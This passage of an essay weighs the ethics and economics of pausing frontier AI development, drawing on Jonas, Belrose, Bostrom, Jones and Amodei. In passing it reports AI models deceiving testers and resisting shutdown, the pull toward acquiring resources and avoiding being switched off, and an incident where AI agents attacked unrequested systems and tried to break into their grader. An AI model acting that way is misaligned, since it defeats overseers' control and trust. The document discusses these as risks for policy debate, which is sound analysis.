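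The most disputed condition is whether humanity is at stake. Häggström argues first that machines could greatly surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, since evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of intelligence and thinking does not seem to require a brain made of cells. Second, he argues that this could happen soon, though he concedes that the timing is open to reasonable debate. Third, he argues that such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless developers align it. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Häggström adds that researchers have already caught models deceiving people in experiments.

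Bareis, Ackerl and Heil are much more sceptical in *AI going rogue?* (2026). They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious, without explaining how. Others calculated probabilities for events that nobody knows how to model. Hardly any discussed the chips, money, data centres and political conditions that AI depends on. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and declining returns to research would prevent the explosive growth in intelligence that many forecasts assume.

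These criticisms damage some arguments more than others. Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Häggström's requires a conscious machine, as Henriques stresses in Yudkowsky's case. Thorstad may be right about the limits, but AI models kept improving rapidly through 2026, so the limits have not yet had the effect he expected. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed papers, so their review doesn't cover the best-known experiments on deceptive models that Häggström cites, which came out that December. They still make a good point about missing conditions. A system that depends on a few enormous data centres and a steady supply of electricity has weaknesses that people could exploit, and anyone who predicts a takeover ought to explain how the system would overcome them.

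The forecasts in these papers differ enormously. Bareis and colleagues cite one paper suggesting that language models could help reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%, and another arguing that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. This disagreement supports Jonas's approach in one way, because he gave the bad forecast priority where knowledge is poor. But if people know so little, a critic can say that the danger isn't well grounded. Knowledge can be poor and the danger well grounded only if people can have good evidence for how a disaster might happen without knowing how likely it is.

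Some of that evidence exists for AI. Experiments can show whether a model deceives its testers or resists being switched off, but not whether a far more capable model could defeat everyone trying to stop it. That's probably enough to call the danger of trying to build superintelligence well grounded. It's harder to call the danger well grounded for every model above the level of GPT-4. Companies have trained many of those since 2023 and humanity has survived, but that doesn't prove the risk was small.

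## From 2023: The objection that pausing could raise the danger

Henriques's comparison assumes that humanity survives if the danger is real and people pause. In September 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about whether pausing would help. Alexander (2023) reports in *Pause For Thought* that all the participants thought AI might destroy the world, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make this more or less likely.

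Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Belrose puts the burden of proof on people who want a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies, whereas Spaemann put it on those who want to proceed when the harm could be vast and irreversible. Belrose also expects any real pause to be much worse than the ideal one. A few Western countries would ban the largest training runs, chip development would continue, less careful countries would catch up, and politicians would eventually lift the ban in a hurry.

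### Computing power that builds up during a halt

Chipmakers keep improving their products during such a halt, so the same money buys more computing power every year, but nobody is allowed to use it for a large training run. This unused computing power is known as a hardware overhang. Once governments lift the halt, developers can go straight to a model far bigger than the last one. Without the halt, they would have built several models of intermediate size, and researchers could have found the faults in each before the next arrived.

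Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After T years it has grown by a factor of

2^(T / 2.5)

which is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. After six months, the length the pause letter asked for, the factor is only about 1.15. Alexander lists the overhang among the reasons why nobody in the debate defended a simple six-month halt, but 15% more computing power is a small jump. The objection is much stronger against a long halt that ends abruptly.

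Some people expect a far bigger jump. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, disputes the whole worry, and one reader answered it with an estimate for a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would multiply computing power by 64. Better algorithms would contribute at least another 64, and bigger budgets a further 8:

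64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

Belrose's trend gives a factor of about 2.3 for three years of better hardware, not 64. The lower figure is more believable because the trend covers 15 years, while the reader extrapolated from the step between two graphics cards. The other two factors assume that research and spending would continue unchanged during a halt. According to the essay, a halt would instead reduce demand for chips, research, supporting infrastructure and staff all at once. Other readers replied that people would still buy chips to run existing models. They are probably right about a halt that covers only the largest training runs, since most of the industry would keep operating.

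In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for the same pattern and found no good example. The land speed record came closest. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car then broke the record, which rose extremely fast for two years without quite returning to its old trend.

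Heninger suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, as with the rules on gene research after 1974. Investors and talented people leave a field that might stay closed, and chipmakers who lose a major customer have less reason to improve their chips. These reasons don't rule out a jump in AI, which depends on one purchased input more than most technologies do, but they make it odd to expect one by default.

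No government has halted frontier training since then, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect, but some of it supports Heninger. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute the recent fall in AI shares to doubts about revenue. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If such doubts can slow construction, a ban on the next generation of models probably would too. New capacity also takes years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip plant.

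wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further and predicts that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period in which investors stay away. That's also an argument against pausing, but it conflicts with Belrose's. If the money doesn't come back, neither does the sudden jump.

Other evidence suggests that developers would catch up quickly after a narrow halt. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying the main training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and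 Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

A jump might also be more dangerous now than in 2023, because AI systems do part of the research. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more computing power now means more AI systems doing research and running more experiments at once. After a long halt, developers could use the hardware they had accumulated to find better methods as well as to train a bigger model.

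The obvious remedy is to lift the halt gradually. Belrose accepts that this would help but doubts politicians would manage it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose leaving the chips in use and limiting what companies do with them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable, and they would move most of this to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that capping capability work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. But a company that went from 15% back to 64% overnight would more than quadruple the computing power it uses for capability work, so this cap would also need to be lifted gradually.

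### What safety researchers would lose

Engineers usually get a complicated system right by watching it fail, changing it and watching again. Belrose thinks a pause would break this loop, because people trying to make strong models safe would have only weaker ones to practise on. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly wrote theory, which Belrose considers of little use and partly misleading. Others thought this too harsh. Daniel Filan argued that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one of Belrose's examples, had got some things right and had described something like the direction of later research.

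Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writes that developing AI safely depends on being able to make new capabilities safe, judge how risky they are, and hold development back when necessary. Belrose complains that holding back damages the ability to make models safe. It could also damage the ability to judge their risks, since people learn what a model might do partly by testing its predecessors.

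Amodei largely agrees with Belrose about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks the situation has changed completely, because today's models are a "gold mine of insight" and an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei had a commercial interest in not stopping in 2023, but he still has one, so his change of position carries some weight.

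One of his reasons is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but the incident casts doubt on Belrose's argument that developers can inspect and adjust everything inside a neural network, and that training would almost surely weaken any secret hostile plan. If training is less reliable than that, AI itself is riskier and a pause would have more benefit. Researchers can also study this real failure without building anything stronger.

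A halt could even increase the amount of safety research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of computing power used for research that doesn't make models more capable rises from 4% to 11%. This works as long as researchers can still learn from current models. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align a superintelligence and thinks it would take many. Over such a long halt, researchers might run out of things to learn from those models and would then be back in something like the position Belrose describes.

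Alexander discusses a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI becomes dangerous so that researchers have the best possible models to study. This would answer Belrose's complaint well if anyone could recognise the right moment. Probably no one can, so the choice is between stopping somewhat too early and risking stopping too late. Researchers would miss some knowledge by stopping early, but they could gain it later by resuming.

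### The price of staying exposed to other dangers

A long halt also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce. Alexander puts the chance that AI will destroy the world at about 20%. But he thinks that without AI, people will more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within 100 years, and he considers synthetic biology the most likely cause of death.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction every year and that safe AI would end this risk at once. Suppose also that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity if developers go ahead today, and a chance p if they go ahead after a ten-year pause. Humanity's chances of survival are then

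Go ahead now: 0.90

Pause first: 0.999¹⁰ × (1 − p) ≈ 0.99 × (1 − p)

Waiting costs about one percentage point of survival, so the pause pays only if p is below about 9.1%. Ten years of work would have to remove roughly a tenth of the danger from AI, which doesn't seem much to ask. The answer changes a good deal with the length of the pause and with how dangerous AI is to begin with:

| Length of pause | Risk AI may still carry afterwards, if it is 10% today | The same, if it is 1% today |
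|---|---|---|
| Six months | 9.95% | 0.95% |
| Ten years | 9.1% | 0.005% |
| Thirty years | 7.3% | No pause this long pays |
| A hundred years | 0.5% | No pause this long pays |

On these figures, someone who thinks AI's risk is 1% should therefore oppose a ten-year pause unless it would make AI almost perfectly safe. By the same calculation, if a pause backfired by creating an overhang that raised AI's risk from 10% to 12%, the chance of survival would fall from 90% to about 87%.

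The yearly figure of 0.1% is probably an overestimate. Barten and Meindertsma, who argued for a pause in 2023 without mentioning Jonas, cite Ord's view that AI is more likely to cause extinction than climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. Ord puts AI's risk at about one in ten within a century, so the other five together should come to less than about 0.1% a year.

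Alexander's figures are more favourable to going ahead. Spread evenly over the century, his 50% is about 0.7% a year, so a ten-year pause would have to cut AI's risk from 20% to about 14% to break even. But his 50% includes decline as well as death, and he expects these dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so the next ten years should be safer than average. He thinks short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

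The example also assumes that safe AI would remove every other danger. If AI only halved them, the ten-year threshold would rise to about 9.5%. AI may also increase some of these dangers before it reduces any. Amodei lists bioterrorism and cyberattacks among the misuses he fears. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies who want governments to develop ways of slowing AI down. One comment on it notes that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to repair the software. With diseases the attacker may have the advantage, because defenders who design a vaccine still have to test, make and distribute it.

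### Claiming Jonas's exception for AI

Belrose doesn't mention Jonas, but a defender of fast development could use Jonas's argument against a pause. Jonas allowed people to stake everything to avert the greatest evil. If AI could prevent a plague or war that might end humanity, building AI would be a rescue rather than an improvement. The example of the approaching asteroid shows that Jonas could hardly limit this exception to nations. Since he tied responsibility to power, people who could have prevented a plague and chose not to would also bear some responsibility for it.

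The defender would have to show that the other danger is real and that it threatens everyone. Climate change is real, but even very severe warming would probably leave survivors, as would most nuclear wars. An engineered pandemic is a better candidate, because somebody could design the germ to spread widely and kill. The decline that Alexander fears would not qualify, since a badly governed country can recover. Jonas's example was a nation facing enslavement that was close and nearly certain unless it acted. A risk of 0.1% a year is serious but leaves time to try other things.

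AI must also be likely to avert the danger. A general expectation that a superintelligence could solve any problem isn't enough, because people who fear AI have to describe a mechanism, and so should those who expect it to save us. For a pandemic, one can imagine a model designing a vaccine within days and helping factories produce it. It's much harder to see how a model would stop a nuclear war, which depends on what governments decide.

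The hardest thing to show is that no smaller stake would suffice. People can look for new germs in sewage, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile good masks. They can also use existing AI models or train narrow ones on biology alone. None of this puts humanity at nearly as much risk as training the most capable general models, and a halt to that training would leave almost all of it in place. The exception would apply only if all these measures together fell far short and a much more capable model would make up the difference.

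wolajacy's slogan is that if no one builds superintelligence, everyone dies. If this means that everyone now alive will die, it was equally true of every earlier generation, and humanity continued. If it means that humanity will die out, it needs the evidence just described. Much of wolajacy's complaint is about the loss of a wonderful future, which Jonas would class as a good that people can live without.

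Amodei has a better claim to the exception. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This danger is as large as the stake, and masks wouldn't protect against it. Fear of domination by such a state is also close to Jonas's own example. But the danger exists only because other people keep building AI, so a halt that covered everyone would remove it while risking less. Even without such a halt, Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down, since it has about nine times China's AI computing power.

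Amodei also objects to comparing AI to a dice roll with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a 10% risk as unchangeable. It is also a good reason to take more time, which is why he wants a slowdown.

If a defender did meet all of these conditions, both courses would put humanity at stake, as with the asteroid. People would then have to compare probabilities, as in the example of the ten-year pause, so the exception would not by itself justify going ahead quickly. But Jonas would also lose the rule he wanted, one that people could follow without such a calculation.

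### The danger of repressive laws

The powers that governments take to enforce a pause could also do harm. Belrose thinks a worldwide pause would require a global authority so strong that it would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Jonas would have to take this seriously, because people under such a tyranny would survive without leading genuine human lives.

Alexander finds the fear of a world dictatorship silly. He argues that global treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or don't keep them, and that even people who dislike AI would withdraw their support once a ban affected their laptops. His argument is convincing for the next few years, when enforcers would need to watch only a small number of large data centres. The auditors whom Larsen and Dean want would check AI companies' records and wouldn't need to look at anyone else's computer.

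It is less convincing about a halt lasting decades. At Belrose's rate of hardware progress, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 625 equally expensive chips in ten years and about 39 in twenty, even without better algorithms. Enforcers would have to watch more and more people to maintain the same limit. Barten and Meindertsma already suggest making sure that new consumer hardware can't train large models, and closely monitoring all hardware that can.

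Milder repression is more likely than a world dictatorship. The magazine New Humanist warned in its Winter 2025 edition that frightened legislators may pass hasty laws and leave them in force after the fear has gone. A 2024 report that proposed international oversight of computing power had itself warned that this could "infringe on civil liberties" and "entrench authoritarian regimes". The magazine doesn't mention Jonas, but one of its points applies to him. It describes "sacred values", commitments that people refuse to weigh against anything else, and argues that they encourage people to act without considering the consequences. Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity is a commitment of this kind. People who hold it could easily forget that each enforcement measure needs its own justification, including evidence that a less intrusive one wouldn't work.

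New Humanist recommends public debate, review by judges and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. However, a ban that lapses on a fixed date ends all at once and could release whatever computing power has built up. A law could avoid this by making the enforcers' powers expire regularly while raising the limit on training in steps.

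## 2003–2026: What delay would cost the living and the future

Even if a pause worked exactly as its supporters hope, with no cheating, no build-up of unused chips and no abuse of power, people would go without the benefits of the halted models. If those benefits included cures, some people would die waiting for them. Henriques treats this loss as small. Writers who have tried to calculate it get very different answers, mostly because they disagree about whose lives to count.

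### Ten trillion lives a second

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the largest estimate. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that 10¹⁰ people could live around each. That is room for 10²³ people at a time. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so if people live for about a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses roughly

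10²³ ÷ (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives

Bostrom rounds this down to "over ten trillion". If people could also live as computer simulations, his figure rises to about 10²⁹.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances of survival by one in 100 million.

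Bostrom therefore ends up close to Jonas, although he gets there by adding up value, which Jonas refused to do. They would disagree about a permanent halt. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits the potential of intelligent life as an existential catastrophe, so for him, giving up advanced technology for good might be nearly as bad as extinction. For Jonas, people who stayed on Earth and ran their own affairs would have lost nothing essential.

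So the size of the future gives no reason to hurry. The case for speed has to rest on the interests of people alive now, as Bostrom recognized in 2003. On a "person-affecting" view, people's obligations are to those who exist or will exist anyway, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

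### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, considers only the harm that delay would do. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which his firm a16z published, declares that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and calls deaths that the missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He lists the precautionary principle as an enemy because he thinks it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. He also says that it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, which is doubtful because the West German government made the principle well known by using it against sulphur from power stations.

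The remark about fire is a fair objection to a rule that forbids anything not proven safe. It doesn't apply to Jonas's ban, because that covers only ventures that could end humanity, and the first people to light a fire were risking no more than their camp.

"Murder" is the wrong word for delay. A regulator who asks for another year of trials doesn't murder the patients who die that year, even if the trials turn out to have been a mistake. Otherwise an investor who put money into a games company instead of a cancer laboratory would be a murderer too. Andreessen also gives no estimate of the danger. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society, but doesn't discuss the risk itself.

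But he is right that deaths from delay are real deaths, and anyone who wants a pause ought to count them.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the calculation he left open in 2003. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

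He considers only people now alive. Without superintelligence they have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, the launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This does not depend much on the 1,400. Suppose someone with 40 years left would have 400 if AI is safe and none if it isn't. That person gains expected years from any risk below 90%. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would drop to about 33%, which is still far above what most people would think sane.

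These thresholds are so high because the alternative is no superintelligence ever. Hardly anyone who wants a pause is proposing that. A pause is a choice between going ahead now and going ahead later, and it gives quite different results. Take the person with 40 or 400 years again, and suppose that five years of delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. The person has a 95% chance of living through the delay. The expected years are then

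Go ahead now: 0.90 × 400 = 360

Wait: 0.95 × 0.95 × 400 + about 5 = 366

The extra five are the years lived during the pause. Someone who would accept a 90% risk rather than never have AI should therefore still prefer to wait, though only just. The answer also changes from one person to the next:

| Chance of living through the five years | Expected years if people wait | Expected years if they go ahead now |
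|---|---|---|
| 99% | 381 | 360 |
| 95% | 366 | 360 |
| 88% | 340 | 360 |
| 50% | 194 | 360 |

The break-even point is a chance of about 93.5%. Most healthy people under 60 are above it. An 85-year-old is probably near the bottom row.

The 88% in the table comes from Bostrom's model, which assumes that everyone has the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. That gives the right average of 40 years left but puts too many of the deaths in the next five years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people, rather than the 2.5% the model assumes.

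This matters a great deal for short pauses. Bostrom gives a formula for the best time to wait:

t = (1 / r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the death rate now and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, people should launch at once. If the risk is 10% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives no wait with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% and a wait of about four years with a rate of 0.8%.

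Bostrom himself points out that the formula, oddly, also favours an early launch when safety progress is very slow, because waiting then gains people little. Under the formula, the best plan is to launch immediately if, at his death rate, the risk of killing everyone is 50% and safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year. Some readers will conclude that the launch is justified, and others that something is wrong with a method that adds up years of life in this way.

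One of Bostrom's refinements is to value extra years less when people already have many, since most people wouldn't accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Applied directly to the example, a figure he takes from health economics for this effect makes 80 years about 1.67 times as good as 40 and lowers the 90% threshold to about 82%. Caring less about the distant future also favours a longer wait, unless life after the wait would be so much better that impatience favours a shorter one.

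His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then wait a few months or years before using it widely, because they can learn most about the danger by studying the system itself. In one version of his model, they test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests expose the most dangerous systems but don't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system whose risk stayed at 20% would still pass five tests in a row about a third of the time.

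None of this commits Bostrom to a policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also appears to have replied that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered. But people can also oppose haste purely out of self-interest. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances, and one of his worries is that AI will kill him before he is 65.

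### How long a wait the living could afford

A simpler calculation gives a limit on what a pause could cost people now alive. Assume the best possible case for speed, in which safe AI would end every death on the day it arrived. Each year of delay then costs about 0.8% of the people alive. If the risk from AI is 10% today, a pause pays for them only if it reduces the risk to roughly the following level:

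- six months: 9.6%
- five years: 6.4%
- ten years: 2.4%
- thirty years: no reduction would be enough

If only humanity's survival counts, a ten-year pause must lower the risk to about 9.1% to be justified. The requirement is much stricter if the lives of people now alive also count, and it rules out a thirty-year halt, because nearly a quarter of them would die during it.

The limit changes quickly if future people count even a little. Suppose all future generations together matter as much as the people alive today, which is a very modest weight. Extinction is then twice as bad, so a year of delay has to reduce the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.8. If future generations matter nine times as much as people alive today, the required reduction falls to 0.08 points. At that weight, cutting the risk from 10% to about 7.5% could justify even a thirty-year halt.

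### Jones's model of growth and risk

AI might make people much richer as well as longer-lived. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) examines how much danger that wealth would justify. He imagines a society that must choose how many years, T, to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g, which he sets at 10%, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone.

The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. American regulators' usual figures imply about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption, a ratio Jones calls v. If δ is 1%, another year of AI costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and adds 10%, so people should use it. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and they should switch it off at once. Jones made up both values of δ, but they lie well within the range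 of expert disagreement.

At 1% the society continues, but v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should stop when

v = g / δ = 10

How soon they get there depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. When it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

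For γ = 1, v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption compared with today. It reaches 10 when c is about 55, so the society stops after 40 years of 10% growth, with a total extinction risk of about 33%. For γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. The society then stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. The acceptable risk from the same technology therefore depends heavily on γ, a feature of human satisfaction that nobody has measured at 55 times today's income. Jones and many other economists find values of γ above 1 more plausible.

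In a second version, people take the whole risk at once and may also gain longer lives. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and half as many deaths | Infinite consumption, and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
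| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk, because a year can only be so good. Halving the death rate is worth far more, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and in this model the added years are as good as the earlier ones. Jones says that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units".

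This result holds even if people care more about the future. Caring more makes them more cautious if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. This assumes that later generations can have longer lives only if people take the gamble now. If the same medicine could arrive 50 years later at a much lower risk, later generations would have it anyway, and gambling now would benefit only those who would otherwise have missed it.

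Jones admits that he leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The published version of his model, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), still concerns whether to continue or stop. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *The AI Dilemma*, an essay named after Jones's paper. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and in the corrected model some pause is best for certain values.

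Jones (2025) has since asked what people should pay for safety if AI comes anyway. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. Jones tried 10 million combinations of assumptions, all ignoring future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year, though it was zero in a third of the cases, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

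A pause that cost every American 5% of a year's income, or about $4,300, would be worth it if it reduced each person's chance of being killed by AI by 0.043 percentage points. Lost income is therefore a weak objection to a pause that does any good, though the loss of cures is a much stronger one.

### Which cures need a stronger model

Most of the medical benefits AI has brought so far came from specialised systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence, has given biologists predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold needed a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train a frontier model. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do than those who worked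 without it. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and to design a drug for it. In a 71-patient trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose breathed somewhat better after 12 weeks and those on the placebo slightly worse, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug works.

A halt to the largest training runs would leave all of this in place. Hospitals could keep installing the mammogram software and chemists could keep designing drugs. The same goes for many of Andreessen's examples. A system that prevents car crashes, for instance, has to be good at driving but doesn't have to be good at everything else.

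General-purpose models matter too, and they have improved quickly. Jones reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 78% on a set of doctoral-level science questions and that its successor, o3, scored 87.7% a few months later, while specialists score about 70% in their own fields. Both models came after GPT-4, so if governments had permanently halted training in March 2023, scientists would now have a much weaker assistant. It's hard to say how many more people would have died so far as a result, because good exam scores and clever hypotheses don't help patients until they lead to treatments.

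Bostrom himself expects no quick fall in death rates from systems just short of superintelligence, because new treatments take years to go through clinical trials and reach patients around the world. A cure that researchers discover five years later will usually reach patients five years later, so slow trials don't justify the comfort that supporters of a pause sometimes take from them. Delay does less harm only where laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test.

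Today's models can't reverse ageing, regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease or cure every other disease. Nobody knows whether a more intelligent model could, or how long the necessary experiments would take. These benefits turn 40 years into 400 or 1,400, which is why a pause looks so harmful, but they have the least evidence behind them. The best-supported benefits would mostly survive a pause.

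Uncertainty should count against the pessimists too, though, since nobody has seen a superintelligence kill anyone either. If models beyond today's would prevent 1% of all deaths, a modest assumption, each year without them would mean about 620,000 preventable deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.008 percentage points.

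### Whether death is an evil to avert

Jonas would have rejected all these calculations. He held that improvement never justifies staking humanity's existence, so it wouldn't matter to him whether the acceptable risk is 4% or 29%. This leaves open whether saving people from death counts as an improvement.

For a woman with a fatal illness, a cure prevents the worst thing that could happen to her, and disease will eventually kill almost everyone. From each person's point of view, an AI catastrophe is another way of dying, only sooner, so Jones can measure longer lives and extinction on the same scale. He concedes that his model treats the death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people feel that the second is worse, and he thinks this instinct could justify more caution.

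If 10% of the population died, the other 90% would bury the dead and carry on, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. For Jonas this difference is decisive. A cure can avert an evil for the patient and still be only an improvement for humanity, and the gamble puts humanity at stake. This answer is consistent, but it depends on a duty to ensure that there are people in the future, which someone who cares only about people now alive has no reason to accept.

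Jonas also doubted the value of the largest potential benefit, a much longer life. In his 1973 article he considered the hope that biologists might slow ageing or put off death indefinitely. He thought that people who hardly ever died would have to stop having children, and the world would lose the newcomers who see everything for the first time. That is a reason to be cautious about 1,400-year lives, but it doesn't justify letting a child die of leukaemia. It would also mean that actual people give up a good deal for the sake of others who, as Jonas himself said, have no right to be born.

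Jonas's ban looks worst when the risk is very small. Imagine an AI system that would certainly end all disease but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Refusing it would leave tens of millions of people to die each year, while using it would cause 8,000 expected deaths among the living, or the equivalent of about eight million if future people counted a thousand times as much. Jonas would have to refuse, and I doubt many of his readers would agree. If the risk were 10% and we could wait a few years for a safer system, refusing would be much easier to defend. It would also be the better choice under most calculations that give the future any weight.

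### Who may accept the risk for whom

Doctors can operate on a heart patient who chooses surgery, or give a dying volunteer an experimental drug that might be fatal. In both cases, the patients risk only their own lives. The risk from a superintelligence cannot be confined to volunteers. It would fall on everyone, including people who had refused and children too young to be asked, and if things went wrong, future generations would never exist. Majority consent would not justify taking that risk, just as a surgeon cannot operate on a whole ward because most of the patients said yes.

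People would disagree about whether to wait. In the five-year example, a healthy 30-year-old gains about 21 expected years if people wait, and someone with an even chance of surviving the wait loses 166. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want superintelligence early. He adds that the best date is earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should. Jones finds that people in poor countries have more to gain from growth, so they could reasonably take a larger risk for it. The rich have the least reason to take that risk, and most of the people who decide how fast to build AI are very rich.

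A pause doesn't have everyone's consent either, since the 85-year-old in the example never agreed to wait. Withholding a possible cure from someone still differs from exposing a healthy person to a new danger, and most legal systems treat the second far more strictly. But the difference is one of degree, and relying on it gets less comfortable as more people wait.

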